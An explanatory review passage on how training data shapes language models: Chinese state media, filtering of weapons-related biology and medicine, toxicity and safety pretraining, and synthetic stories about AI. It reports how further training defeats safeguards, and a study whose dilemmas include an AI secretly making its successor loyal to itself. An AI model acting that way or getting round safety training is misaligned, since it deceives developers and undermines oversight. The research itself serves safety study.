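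Even the average measures only how often the answers became more favourable, not by how much, so a slight change in every answer would produce a rate of 100%. The researchers therefore also had GPT-4o rate each answer on its own as favourable or not. Scripted news again had the largest effect.

The effect was strongest for questions in simplified Chinese, the script of the training articles. It carried over to traditional Chinese and Japanese, and less to Korean. The more tokens each shares with simplified Chinese, the stronger the effect was. English answers also changed, though less than Chinese ones. Answers about other countries changed much less than answers about China.

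### How closely the experiment resembles real training

In ordinary pretraining, state media is mixed with other text. Llama's extra pretraining used only the experimental text and came after its original pretraining. Recent examples tend to influence a model more, because later training partly overwrites earlier learning. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and describe the experiment as evidence of a plausible mechanism, without claiming to know how well it imitates commercial training.

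Scripted news made up 100% of the extra training text in one arm of the experiment, while state-coordinated text makes up 1.64% of Chinese CulturaX. This difference could matter a great deal. But that 1.64% amounts to 3.1 million documents, far more than the experiment's 64,000 short examples, and the share is much higher among the documents most relevant to questions about Chinese leaders. To learn how these factors balance, researchers would need to vary the share of scripted news in a realistic mixture, which this experiment didn't do.

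Llama 2 is also small and old. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 8B, a newer but even smaller model, and reached the same conclusions. Changing the size of the LoRA addition made little difference.

Another of their checks is more of a problem for the argument. When they translated the instructions into Chinese before the final stage of training, all three corpora had a smaller effect. Post-training in the same language can therefore weaken what a model picked up from its corpus, even when nobody designed the instructions to do so. Commercial models go through much more post-training than this, so we can't infer from the Llama result how large the effect would be in ChatGPT.

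### Chinese and English answers from commercial models

The shift in Llama was larger in Chinese than in English, so a commercial model that has learned from Chinese state media should give more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English. The researchers registered this prediction in advance and tested it in the fourth study. They asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that readers couldn't tell which language each was originally in. Nine research assistants then chose the more favourable answer in each pair.

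They chose the answer to the Chinese prompt 75.3% of the time on questions about China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, on questions about other countries. The 52.8% is an average over these control questions, and the assistants leaned clearly towards Chinese on some of them and towards English on others.

The researchers then asked the models 828 questions about six countries and used language models to judge the answers. On questions about China, the judges preferred the answer to the Chinese prompt 68.8% of the time for Claude 3 Sonnet, 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for Claude 3 Opus. For each company, the larger model had the larger gap. Some models' answers about Russia and North Korea were also more favourable in Chinese, but answers about Britain and the United States showed no clear pattern. Because model judges may be biased, the researchers corrected the estimates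 using a sample of human judgements, but the estimates barely changed.

These models are now old. The researchers wrote on the political science site Good Authority that the paper spent almost a year and a half in review. For *Model Audit*, the project's rerun with newer models, they replaced the single judge with a panel of six models from different developers. The newer models tend to be even more favourable to China in Chinese.

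Researchers who look only at the gap between languages can miss a slant, because a model that praised the Chinese government equally in Chinese and English would have no gap. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, gave answers more favourable to China than GPT-4o's on 99% of the questions, in both languages. This comparison with GPT-4o can't separate the effects of DeepSeek's training data from those of its post-training, and Pan and Xu's comparison of Chinese and foreign models has the same problem.

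*Cross-Model Audit*, another page on the project's site, describes a way to compare models and languages on a single scale. The researchers give each of nine recent models one score for Chinese and another for English, using the Bradley–Terry formula for paired contests. If two entries have scores *a* and *b*, the first should win with probability

eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ)

Equal scores give each a 50% chance, and a lead of 1 gives the higher scorer a chance of about 73%. On this scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro is the most favourable to China in both languages.

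The fifth study used real users' questions instead of the researchers' own. The researchers took 822 prompts that mention Xi Jinping or the Communist Party from WildChat, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT, and another 130 from two Chinese question-and-answer sites. Every model was again more favourable in Chinese. The researchers also hand-labelled a sample of WildChat that included 98 conversations about Chinese politics. In 46 of these, users asked the model to write something, often for school or work, and in 29 they asked for information or an opinion. Some of this slant may therefore end up in essays and reports whose readers don't know that a model wrote them.

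### Press freedom in 37 countries

People who write in Chinese may think better of China than people who write in English do, even without propaganda. The near-even result for other countries shows that models don't favor every country more in Chinese, but it doesn't rule out ordinary patriotism as an explanation. In their sixth study, Waight and colleagues approached this problem by looking beyond China.

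They chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. They asked four models roughly 134 questions about each country, in that language and in English, and compared the results with the country's World Press Freedom Index score. For countries with less press freedom, the models tended to be more favourable to the country in its own language than in English. For the countries with the most press freedom, including Sweden, Norway and Estonia, the two Claude models showed almost no difference between languages, and the GPT models were slightly less favourable in the national language.

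Patriotism alone does not easily explain this pattern, unless patriotism is stronger where the press is less free. The pattern largely disappeared when the researchers asked about the United States and China instead of the home country, although answers in the languages of less free countries favoured China somewhat. The home-country pattern held under most changes to the measure of press freedom and the comparison language. It was much weaker for questions about named leaders, perhaps because Claude avoids judging politicians.

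Still, this is a correlation across 37 countries, only six of which fall into the lowest category of press freedom. None of the checks adjusts for national wealth, which tends to be higher in free countries, or for the amount of text online in each language, which varies widely.

The researchers also tested a factual question, asking three models, in the main languages of 59 countries, at what age a child should receive particular vaccine doses. When a country's official schedule differed from the American one, the models gave the American age between 50.8% and 68.8% of the time. The researchers still see signs that health authorities influence answers in their own languages, but the dominance of English text can evidently outweigh local sources on factual questions, at least when local sources are scarce.

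### Comparing two scripts of the same language

Ahmed and colleagues removed the difference in language by comparing simplified with traditional Chinese characters. Besides word embeddings and sentiment scores, they used a classifier that labels text as censored or uncensored. They trained it on articles from Baidu Baike and Chinese Wikipedia, and it correctly labelled 91% of a separate set of news articles from Chinese state media and the Chinese edition of the *New York Times*.

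For four of the seven models (GPT-4o, both Gemini models and Llama 3.2), the classifier labelled significantly more answers as censored in simplified characters than in traditional ones. Llama also showed a difference on ordinary nouns, so only the other three are clear cases. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with almost no censored labels in simplified characters and a substantial number in traditional ones. The classifier may partly be detecting differences between mainland and overseas writing. Its success with news articles doesn't rule this out, because state media and the *New York Times* differ in style as well as in censorship.

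The sentiment scores give more direct evidence about political slant. Six of the seven models were more positive about pro-government subjects in simplified characters and about dissidents in traditional characters, as one would expect from censored training data.

Refusals are harder to interpret. Across all the models, Ahmed and colleagues counted 9,835 refusals in traditional characters and 7,850 in simplified ones. They treated a significant difference in either direction as possible evidence of censorship bias, but censorship would more likely produce more refusals in simplified characters, the more censored script. The difference probably has more to do with safety training, which may work differently in the two scripts.

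*Characterizing Bias* (Lyu, Kang and colleagues, 2025) points out that models may also not be equally capable in simplified and traditional characters. The two scripts share many tokens, and in the Llama experiment, state-scripted news in simplified characters strongly affected answers in traditional ones. A comparison between scripts therefore probably underestimates the influence of state media, which can affect answers in both.

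### Added praise and missing criticism

Waight and colleagues argue that none of their six studies is decisive alone, but state control of the media explains all of them better than any rival explanation does. This is a reasonable argument that state media affects models' answers. Studies 1 and 2 show that the text is available and that models have learned some of it, and the Llama experiment shows that it can change answers. The remaining studies find the expected pattern in commercial models, but they don't establish how much of it comes from state media, because companies could also have post-trained their models differently in each language.

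The studies provide less clear evidence about censorship. The Llama experiment tested the effect of adding favourable articles but not of deleting unfavourable ones. The scripted and unscripted articles had both passed through the same censorship system, and many of the general web pages came from the censored Chinese internet, so comparing the three models can't measure the effect of deletion. The study of 37 countries can't separate the effects of what a government promotes from the effects of what it suppresses, because a press freedom score reflects both.

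Developers could reduce the amount of official praise in training data by filtering out scripted news, if the filter could find it on ordinary commercial websites, but they would need a different remedy to restore the criticism that censors had deleted. To measure the effect of the missing criticism, researchers would need to start with an uncensored corpus, remove the critical documents, and compare models trained on each version.

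## What a model knows when a subject is filtered out of its training data

Safety researchers have run deletion experiments of this kind, but they removed scientific subjects rather than criticism of a government. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice exam on related but harmless knowledge, rather than testing for dangerous skills directly.

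### Keywords, classifiers and thresholds

The main corpus had about 410 million documents, too many for people to read, so the researchers filtered it in two stages. The first stage used a list of keywords. To make the list, they had a language model extract technical terms from 15,231 papers on the subject, checked the terms in a second pass, and dropped those that were too common in papers on ordinary biology, which left 6,178. Any document with fewer than two of these terms stayed in the corpus without further checks, as more than nine in ten did.

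The second stage was a classifier that the researchers had trained on about 198,000 labelled documents. It estimated the probability that each flagged document was about the subject. O'Brien and colleagues set a very low threshold, removing every document with a probability above 0.0105, or just over 1%. This removed 4.96% of the documents in the data for the last part of training, compared with 2.02% at a threshold of 0.5. The whole pipeline added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

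Recall is the share of documents on the subject that a filter catches, and precision is the share of the documents it removes that are on the subject. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but usually lowers precision. The keyword list alone had a recall of 98% and a precision of 44% to 58%, depending on the test set, so about half of what it flagged was harmless.

The 98% is probably too optimistic, because the test set contained only web pages that the keyword list had already flagged and so couldn't reveal relevant pages that the list had missed. A filter is also only a proxy, as Glarou and Jaggi (2026) point out in *DETER*. It removes the documents that seem most likely to teach a subject, but a model may still learn the subject from what remains.

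### What survives a filter that catches 99%

Suppose that a corpus has 500 billion tokens and that one token in a thousand belongs to text about the subject, which makes 500 million. A filter with recall *r* leaves

500 million × (1 − r)

of them. At a recall of 99%, 5 million tokens survive, about as much text as fifty books. The table shows what might happen at three thresholds, with invented values for recall and precision.

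| Threshold | Recall | Precision | Tokens on the subject that survive | Other tokens lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 90% | 50 million | 50 million |
| Low | 99% | 50% | 5 million | 495 million |
| Very low | 99.9% | 10% | 0.5 million | 4.5 billion |

Each row of the table leaves a tenth as much text on the filtered subject as the row above it, and removes roughly ten times as much unrelated text. Even the last row removes less than 1% of the corpus, which a developer might accept. But that text would come mostly from neighbouring subjects, and the model might become noticeably worse at them.

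Five million tokens is not negligible. Waight and colleagues shifted Llama's answers about China with less scripted news than that, although their news came in one block, while the text that a filter misses is scattered through the whole corpus. The missed text is also unlikely to be typical, because a filter tends to miss passing mentions in documents about something else and documents written in a style that the classifier has rarely seen.

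### Models trained without the subject

O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, on 550 billion tokens each. The first 500 billion tokens came from web pages, and the last 50 billion came from a mixture with extra science and instruction-following examples. They trained one model on unfiltered data. For a second, the "strong filter" model, they removed every document the keyword list flagged, about 8% of the web pages and 9% of the later mixture. For a third, the "weak filter" model, they filtered the web pages the same way but used the classifier to restore some of the flagged documents in the later mixture.

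The researchers also had to fix the test, WMDP-Bio. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, and three other language models all got 405 of its 1,273 questions right from the answer options alone. The researchers dropped those questions. They also made a cloze version, in which the model rates each answer separately without seeing the others. Guessing would score about 25% on either version.

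| Model | Filtered subject, multiple choice | Filtered subject, cloze | General knowledge (MMLU, 57 subjects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 42.97% | 36.34% | 44.92% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% | 43.21% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% | 44.82% |

On the cloze version, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. On the multiple-choice version, filtering removed only about half of the unfiltered model's lead over chance. The remaining lead could come from test-taking tricks that still work on the repaired exam or from facts the filter missed, and the scores don't show which. Extra practice on almost 99,000 other multiple-choice items raised the filtered and unfiltered models' scores by the same two points, so unfamiliarity with exams doesn't explain the filtered models' low scores.

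General knowledge hardly suffered. EleutherAI, which led the project, concludes in its article *Deep Ignorance* that filtering too little is a more common problem than filtering too much. That may understate the harm from filtering, because the main tests of retained knowledge left out virology and medical genetics, where one would expect the most collateral damage. The researchers excluded both fields because they overlap with the filtered subject.

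The researchers also tried altering text instead of removing it. They had a language model rewrite the papers with false information and mixed the results into the last part of training. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone and often raised scores on the filtered subject. They suspect that the fake papers made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better, and that errors invented separately for each paper didn't form a coherent false belief.

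### Comparison with post-training safeguards

The tests compared filtering with circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal activity whenever the model processes text on the chosen subject. When applied to the unfiltered model, circuit breaking lowered the exam scores about as much as filtering did, slightly more on multiple choice and slightly less on cloze.

The difference appeared when O'Brien and colleagues trained the models further on 24,453 papers about the filtered subject, the same kind of papers the exam's writers had drawn their questions from. The models went through the papers twice, which took 10,000 steps (adjustments of the parameters) and about 305 million tokens. The filtered models improved but still scored below the unfiltered one. The model with circuit breaking returned to the unfiltered model's level after a small fraction of this training.

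Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but had no effect on the filtered models' scores. Articles on other subjects can't supply the missing biology, so the model with circuit breaking must have had the knowledge all along.

This is good evidence that filtering leaves a model with less knowledge of a subject than circuit breaking, one kind of post-training, does. It is only indirect evidence about refusals, because refusal training teaches a model to decline, while circuit breaking makes it fail at the subject. Also, none of these models had been trained as chatbots.

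In absolute terms, the filtered models didn't withstand much. The further training took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and EleutherAI speaks of "resistance" rather than "robustness" because it expects that enough good data would defeat any filter. O'Brien and colleagues hope that such data will be hard to get, since the exam and the collections of papers that go with it cost over $200,000 to make. A political censor couldn't count on this, because collecting accounts of a famous massacre doesn't require a team of experts.

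A filtered model's resistance to relearning also depends on how it is measured. Glarou and Jaggi removed medical documents from the training data of a one-billion-parameter model, then found that training it on about 100,000 tokens of medical articles let it predict such articles as well as an unfiltered model. Part of that recovery probably came from learning the style of medical writing, which a model learns much faster than the answers to an exam.

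### Filtering single tokens

A document filter has to keep or remove each document whole, but real documents often mix subjects. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford tried to remove medicine from a corpus of educational web pages while keeping biology. About 23% of the documents contained no medical tokens, and in the documents that their document classifier marked as medical, half of the tokens had nothing to do with medicine. A model can learn from even small amounts of text on a subject. Rathi and Radford recall that OpenAI's early model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from short quotations in the English pages it was trained on.

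Rathi and Radford therefore trained a classifier to judge every token in its context, so that it could mark "virus" in a page about influenza and leave it alone in a page about computers. They used the marks in two ways. The first, loss masking, leaves the text intact but drops the marked tokens from the sum that training minimises. With *m* equal to 0 for a marked token and 1 for any other, the sum becomes

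−Σ m log p(token | preceding text)

With the first filtering method, the model still sees the medical words but isn't trained to predict them. The second method, removal, also skips that training, and it replaces each marked token with a placeholder so the model never sees the word.

They trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and reported the effect of filtering as a reduction in effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. As it grows, the model's loss on new text (the average of −log p) falls along a fairly regular curve. The researchers plotted this curve for unfiltered models on medical articles, then measured a filtered model's loss on the same articles. The filtered model's effective compute on medicine is the compute an unfiltered model would need to reach that loss. If a filtered model took 3,000 units of compute to train but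 predicts medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 100, filtering has reduced its effective compute on medicine by a factor of 30.

Document filtering set the largest models back by a factor of about 30 in compute, and removing tokens set them back by a factor of more than 7,000. The difference in loss is smaller, because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If each tenfold increase in compute cut the loss by 10%, a factor of 30 would raise the loss by about 17% and a factor of 7,000 would raise it by about 50%.

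The larger figure also seems to involve some extrapolation. In models like these, compute grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters, so an unfiltered model with a 7,000th of the largest model's compute would have about 22 million parameters, fewer than the 61 million in the smallest model in the series.

The largest filtered models scored near chance on an American medical licensing exam and an Indian entrance exam, but did not do noticeably worse in subjects far from medicine. When the researchers asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the unfiltered model answered contaminated food and named the right bacterium. The model with document filtering also described food poisoning, but named *Salmonella* and *E. coli* as the cause. The model with loss masking attributed botulism to bullying, peer pressure and social media. All three answers were fluent,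 and nothing in the last one indicated that the model had never learned about the disease.

Starting the filter 40% of the way through training made it about ten times less effective. When Rathi and Radford deliberately flipped some of the classifier's labels, a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective.

They also compared filtering with RMU, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to produce random internal activity on the unwanted subject. Retraining the largest models to the unfiltered level on medical text took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, three times as many after loss masking, and 1.5 times as many after document filtering. Their headline claim of tenfold robustness therefore applies to token removal, but not to the document filters that most developers could build today.

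### Teaching a filtered model to refuse

A model can learn to refuse questions about a subject that was filtered out of its training data, but how well it learns depends on the filtering method. Rathi and Radford trained their largest models to refuse medical questions and answer all others. After token removal, the model refused new medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered model did, without refusing noticeably more ordinary ones. After loss masking, it refused medical questions slightly less often than the unfiltered model. After document filtering, it refused ordinary questions almost as often as medical ones.

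Their explanation is that refusal becomes easy when the forbidden words are also unfamiliar, because the model only has to separate tokens it has trained on from tokens it hasn't. Consistent with this, a probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity) could tell medical from non-medical text almost as well in the filtered models as in the unfiltered one, but probes on the token-filtered models did much worse at telling neurology from infectious disease.

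A censor could therefore filter a model's training data and also train it to refuse, and the refusals would hide its ignorance. Someone looking inside a model for suppressed knowledge could also be misled, because a probe may detect that a question is about medicine, or about 1989, even if the model knows nothing more about the subject.

### Containing the text that a filter misses

Selective gradient masking accepts that some text on the subject will slip through and tries to control where in the model it ends up. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, describe the procedure:

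1. Reserve a small part of the network for the unwanted subject.
2. On text with a label for that subject, update only the reserved part.
3. On text that is confidently about something else, switch the reserved part off, so that the rest of the network learns to manage without it.
4. On all remaining text, including whatever the classifier missed, train as usual.
5. When training ends, set the reserved part to zero.

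Although the fourth step lets missed documents update the whole network, in practice they mostly update the reserved part. That part already contributes most to predicting the subject, so it receives the largest updates when the model trains on a new document about it. Shilov and colleagues measured the size of the updates and found this pattern.

The researchers tested the method on a model with 64 million parameters that learned from children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. When they left 1% of the Spanish text unlabelled, the final model was almost as bad at Spanish as one that had never seen any. An ordinary filter that missed the same 1% left the model clearly better at it. When they left 20% unlabelled, or 144 million tokens, the final model knew as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, less than 1% of the missed text.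 With an ordinary filter, every missed token has its full effect. If the same rate held, the 5 million surviving tokens in the earlier example would have the effect of about 34,000.

Spanish is easy to separate from English because the two languages share so few words. Shilov and colleagues also removed biology, which has a much less clear boundary, from a model with 254 million parameters that they trained on Wikipedia. At the same level of general knowledge, their model was worse at biology than models trained on filtered data, as they intended. It took 5% to 6% more compute to reach a given level of general performance, and the removal withstood further training about as well as filtering did. They measured all of this by loss, since the models were too small for a meaningful exam.

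A developer who uses this method has the complete model until the last step and can keep a copy. This would suit a company that wants to offer medical researchers a fuller version, or a government that wants an uncensored model for its own officials.

It isn't clear whether text that a filter misses matters more or less as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective with model size across the range of sizes they tested, but they suspect the trend could reverse once models can learn a subject from a handful of examples. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that deliberately poisoning a model's training data takes roughly the same number of documents whatever the model's size. If the same is true of learning ordinary facts, larger models need better filters, because they train on more text and a filter misses more documents in it.

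### Facts supplied in the prompt

A model trained on filtered data lacks facts about the filtered subject, but it can still use them when they appear in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues had a language model write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of papers about the filtered subject. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they saw only the question, but came close to the unfiltered model when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking kept models from using the abstract this way, and a model with both filtering and circuit breaking resisted more kinds of attack than a model with only one of them. But no combination held up when the model was trained further on the papers and then given the questions with the abstracts.

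An operator who used a filtered model in a chat service with web search would therefore have to censor the search results too. Even then, the operator could not stop a user from pasting in a newspaper article about 1989 and asking for a summary.

EleutherAI sees an advantage in this for companies that keep their models on their own servers. They could train one filtered model and give only trusted users access to a database of the missing material.

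### Inferring a missing fact from what remains

Even a perfect filter removes only explicit statements. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could work out a fact from hints scattered across many training documents, none of which states it. They gave five well-known cities code names such as "City 50337", then trained GPT-3.5 further on about 5,000 statements per city, each giving the city's distance or direction from a place at least 2,000 kilometres away. Afterwards they asked the model what country City 50337 was in, or what people commonly ate there, without showing it any of those statements again.

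Without writing out any reasoning, the model often identified the city as Paris, and across the five cities it consistently beat a baseline that allowed for lucky guesses. A copy that hadn't been trained on the statements essentially failed when it was given up to 200 of them in its prompt and couldn't reason in writing, so the inference must have happened during training. In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from single tosses, and the definition of a mathematical function from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 wherever the researchers compared them. The results were unreliable, though, and GPT-3.5 never learned some of the functions.

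This experiment made inference easier than a real filter would. The training data contained only hints, but the model had already learned about Paris in pretraining, so it only had to attach a new name to a familiar place. A model whose corpus lacks every account of the killings in 1989 would have to reconstruct an event that it has no concept of. Its corpus might still mention martial law in Beijing that May, foreign sanctions that summer, and students who went into exile. From these it might infer that the government had crushed a protest, but it could hardly infer how many people died.

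The model might also infer something false about the filtered subject. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (*Generalization or Hallucination?*, 2025) argue that the same mechanism produces both correct inferences from training data and invented ones, because models link concepts that occur together whether or not one causes the other. So when a model confidently describes a filtered event, that is weak evidence that the filter missed text about it.

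The reliability of the remaining sources may also matter. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which models absorbed more from sources whose statements fit the rest of the training data than from sources that the rest contradicted. A government that replaces a deleted account with a false one may thus need to remove any remaining facts that contradict it.

### Technical knowledge and historical events

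O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering worked in their case because precise scientific facts come from a small share of documents. They contrast such facts with habits like rudeness or a willingness to help with anything, which a model can pick up almost anywhere in its training data. Attempts to filter out those habits have had mixed results. A famous historical event is a precise fact, but it also appears almost anywhere, so it doesn't fit neatly into either group.

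Specialised biology is easier to filter by keyword than the 1989 killings in Beijing, because thousands of its terms rarely occur in other writing. The main keywords for the killings are a date and the name of Tiananmen Square, which also appears in travel guides and reports of military parades. A keyword filter would have to discard a great deal of harmless text about Beijing or miss many references to the killings. Mentions also occur in memoirs, song lyrics, obituaries and football forums, often as half a sentence in a document about something else. Token filtering should handle these better than document filtering, provided its classifier recognises allusions.

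Facts repeated across many documents are even harder to filter out. A laboratory method consists of many details, each of which may appear in only a few papers, so a filter that catches 99% of the text can easily remove some of them entirely. Nearly all documents about a massacre, however, repeat the same central fact. If the 5 million surviving tokens in the earlier example came from 500-token documents, there would be 10,000 documents, and most would mention that soldiers had killed civilians. A filter might then remove the names of the victims, the sequence of events and the disputes over the death toll, but still leave plenty of text from which the model could learn that the massacre happened. None of these experiments involved filtering out a historical event, so nobody has yet tested this prediction.

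## Selecting training text to shape a model's values

Values are harder to filter out of a corpus than facts, because almost any document can convey values. A cookery blog can show contempt for foreigners, and a report on a strike can favour the employer without stating an opinion. Developers probably first changed their models' values by accident, when they cleaned web text for other reasons. Since 2025, several groups have trained models to test whether they could do this on purpose.

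### Side effects of ordinary filters

Google trained T5, an early language model, on C4, a large collection of web pages. To keep out pornography, the makers of C4 discarded every page that contained a word on a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) sorted a random sample of 100,000 discarded pages into 50 clusters by vocabulary. Only 16 clusters, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other clusters dealt with science, medicine, law or politics.

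The paper also measured which groups of people the blocklist affected most, using pointwise mutual information:

log [P(discarded and mentions the term) / (P(discarded) × P(mentions the term))]

The result is 0 if the blocklist discards pages with the term as often as other pages. In an invented example, if it discards 10% of all pages but 30% of those that mention "bisexual", the ratio is 3 and its natural logarithm is about 1.1. Of 22 search patterns for identities, those for sexual orientation scored highest, above those for race and ethnicity. The sexual orientation terms included "heterosexual", so the high scores probably arose because the blocklist matched sexual vocabulary. The loss still mainly affects gay and bisexual people, because writers rarely describe anyone as heterosexual.

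These counts describe the corpus but don't measure how a model trained on it writes about gay people. The Baidu Baike embeddings suggest that the model might learn only weak associations, or that it might learn whatever the surviving pages contain.

Developers also filter out toxic text, meaning abusive or hateful language, usually with a classifier. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023) compared models trained on data filtered with different levels of strictness. Filtering for general quality improved the models even when it removed more than 10% of the text. Models trained with heavy toxicity filtering produced the least toxic text but were also the worst at recognising toxicity.

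### Why some toxic text may help

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* that a model needs a clear internal representation of toxicity before anyone can reliably steer it away from toxicity.

Models seem to represent many concepts as directions in the space of their internal activity. There are more concepts than dimensions, so the directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept *i* as its greatest overlap with any other concept *j*:

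Eᵢ = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|, over every j other than i

Each v is a direction of length 1, so the product is the cosine of the angle between two directions. Suppose the directions for toxicity and religion have a cosine of 0.8. Pushing the model's activity one unit away from toxicity then also pushes it 0.8 units away from religion, and the model may stop making sense when it discusses a church. If the cosine is 0.1, the side effect almost disappears.

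Li and colleagues expected a rare concept to be more entangled than a common one. They tested this in a toy model that had to fit twelve sequences into four dimensions. When they made four sequences rare, those four overlapped heavily with others. As they added more examples of the rare sequences, the overlap fell sharply.

They then trained Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, on about 20 billion tokens of C4. They added posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum full of abuse, in six proportions from 0% to 25% of the total. They kept the amount of clean text constant so that any harm would come from the added posts rather than a shortage of clean text.

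A probe for toxicity was more accurate in the model trained on the most 4chan text than in the model trained on none. The average improvement was only about one percentage point, but more of the model's attention heads (components that carry information between words) separated toxic from harmless text very accurately. These heads matter for steering, which shifts the activity of a chosen set of heads while the model writes.

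Without steering, the models wrote more toxic text as the share of 4chan data rose. With steering, their text became less toxic as the share rose, until adding more 4chan data made it more toxic again. Li and colleagues included a 25% share only to find that turning point, and they don't recommend using that much.

Steering doesn't change the model's parameters, so this is not direct evidence that toxic data makes refusal training work better. Another problem is that anyone who downloads the model can run it without steering, and it is then more toxic than a model trained on clean text.

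Removing medical words made refusals easier to teach, as the previous section described, but Rathi and Radford point out that toxicity is a harder case. The words in a toxic post also occur in harmless ones, so a model trained on clean text can't use unfamiliar words as a cue to refuse. Political opinions are probably more like toxicity than medicine, because attacks on a government use much the same words as defences of it.

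### Rewriting harmful text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid this problem by keeping the harmful subjects and changing how the text presents them. They scored web pages from 0 (safe) to 5 (most harmful), then trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different mixtures of data.

For pages with scores of 1 to 3, another language model wrote new versions that explain the harm. It turned the caption of a postcard showing the 1920 lynching of three Black men in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation in which a child asks about the picture and a parent explains racism. In the published excerpt, the parent never mentions the town or the year. The researchers report that general test scores stayed about the same, but the example shows that a rewrite can leave out facts while improving a text's attitude.

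For the worst pages, the language model wrote dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses. It then turned those dialogues into articles on why such requests are wrong. The researchers call these articles moral education.

All the models went through the same kind of post-training, which included training to refuse harmful requests, and they almost never complied with such requests afterwards. The researchers then trained them on school mathematics problems, because even harmless extra training tends to weaken refusals. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests after the mathematics training.

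| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web pages | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting all the harmful text made the model slightly easier to misuse. Maini and colleagues think the model couldn't respond well to harmful requests because it had never seen anything like them, which matches Li's explanation. The increase is only five points, though, and the later rows are harder to interpret as a change in values. Refusal dialogues are normally used in post-training, so a model pretrained on them has had more practice at refusing. The moral education articles are better evidence because they contain arguments but no examples of refusal. By the researchers' own figures, the articles lowered the rate by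 5.1 points and the refusal dialogues lowered it by 8.5, although the researchers say the articles brought the largest gain.

They also annotated harmful passages by inserting a special warning marker at 5% of positions. When the finished model writes, a search procedure looks one token ahead and drops the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the marker. Models that had learned the marker in pretraining complied with about 8% of harmful requests, compared with about 30% for models that had learned it only in post-training.

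### Stories about AI in an AI's training data

Language models learn about AI from the web, where much of the writing on the subject describes machines that deceive people or seize power. A model playing an AI assistant might imitate those machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens.

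For one model, the researchers used a blocklist to remove about 9% of the documents, which discussed AI or mentioned fictional villains such as HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. For others, they kept the ordinary text and added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faces a difficult choice and behaves either well or badly. These documents imitated news stories, research papers, lectures and science fiction, and they explained why the AI had rejected the alternative.

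The test consisted of 4,174 dilemmas, each with two options. In one dilemma, the model has to design its own successor, and it can either follow its developers' specification or secretly make the successor loyal to itself. The misalignment rate is how often a model chooses the option its developers wouldn't want. The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the dilemmas. The researchers wrote none for the other 1,503, so the results on those show whether the effect extends to new cases.

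| Training text | Covered dilemmas: base model | Covered: after post-training | New dilemmas: base model | New: after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 35% | 40% | 29% |
| AI discussion removed | 31% | 31% | 22% | 25% |
| Badly behaved AI added throughout | 51% | 27% | 40% | 19% |
| Badly behaved AI added at the end | 74% | 46% | 68% | 39% |
| Well-behaved AI added throughout | 9% | 13% | 6% | 10% |
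| Well-behaved AI added at the end | 1% | 15% | 1% | 13% |

"At the end" means during a further billion tokens of pretraining, half of them synthetic. A model that answered at random would score 50%, so the ordinary base model had only a slight preference for the better option. The rise to 51% could therefore reflect confusion as much as bad values, but 74% is too far above 50% to be explained by confusion.

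Adding good examples did far more than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to dilemmas that the documents hadn't covered. Much of the effect also survived post-training on more than two million example conversations and about 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. On the dilemmas the documents did cover, the gap between the ordinary model and the one whose training documents showed well-behaved AI throughout was 36 points before post-training and 22 after.

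The benefit of filtering shrank more, from 14 points to 4. But when the post-trained models were told in a prompt that they were AI assistants, the ordinary model's rate rose to 41% while the filtered model's stayed at 31%. This fits the idea that the ordinary model had learned to associate the words "AI assistant" with bad behaviour.

Spreading bad examples throughout pretraining surprisingly led to a better model after post-training than ordinary text did. Tice and colleagues suggest that the model had learned to represent misbehaviour clearly enough for post-training to target it, as Li's account would predict. But the same kind of documents at the end of pretraining led to a worse model. Pretraining each model took about 20,000 hours of processor time, so the researchers could do only one run per mixture, and chance may have contributed to the contrast.

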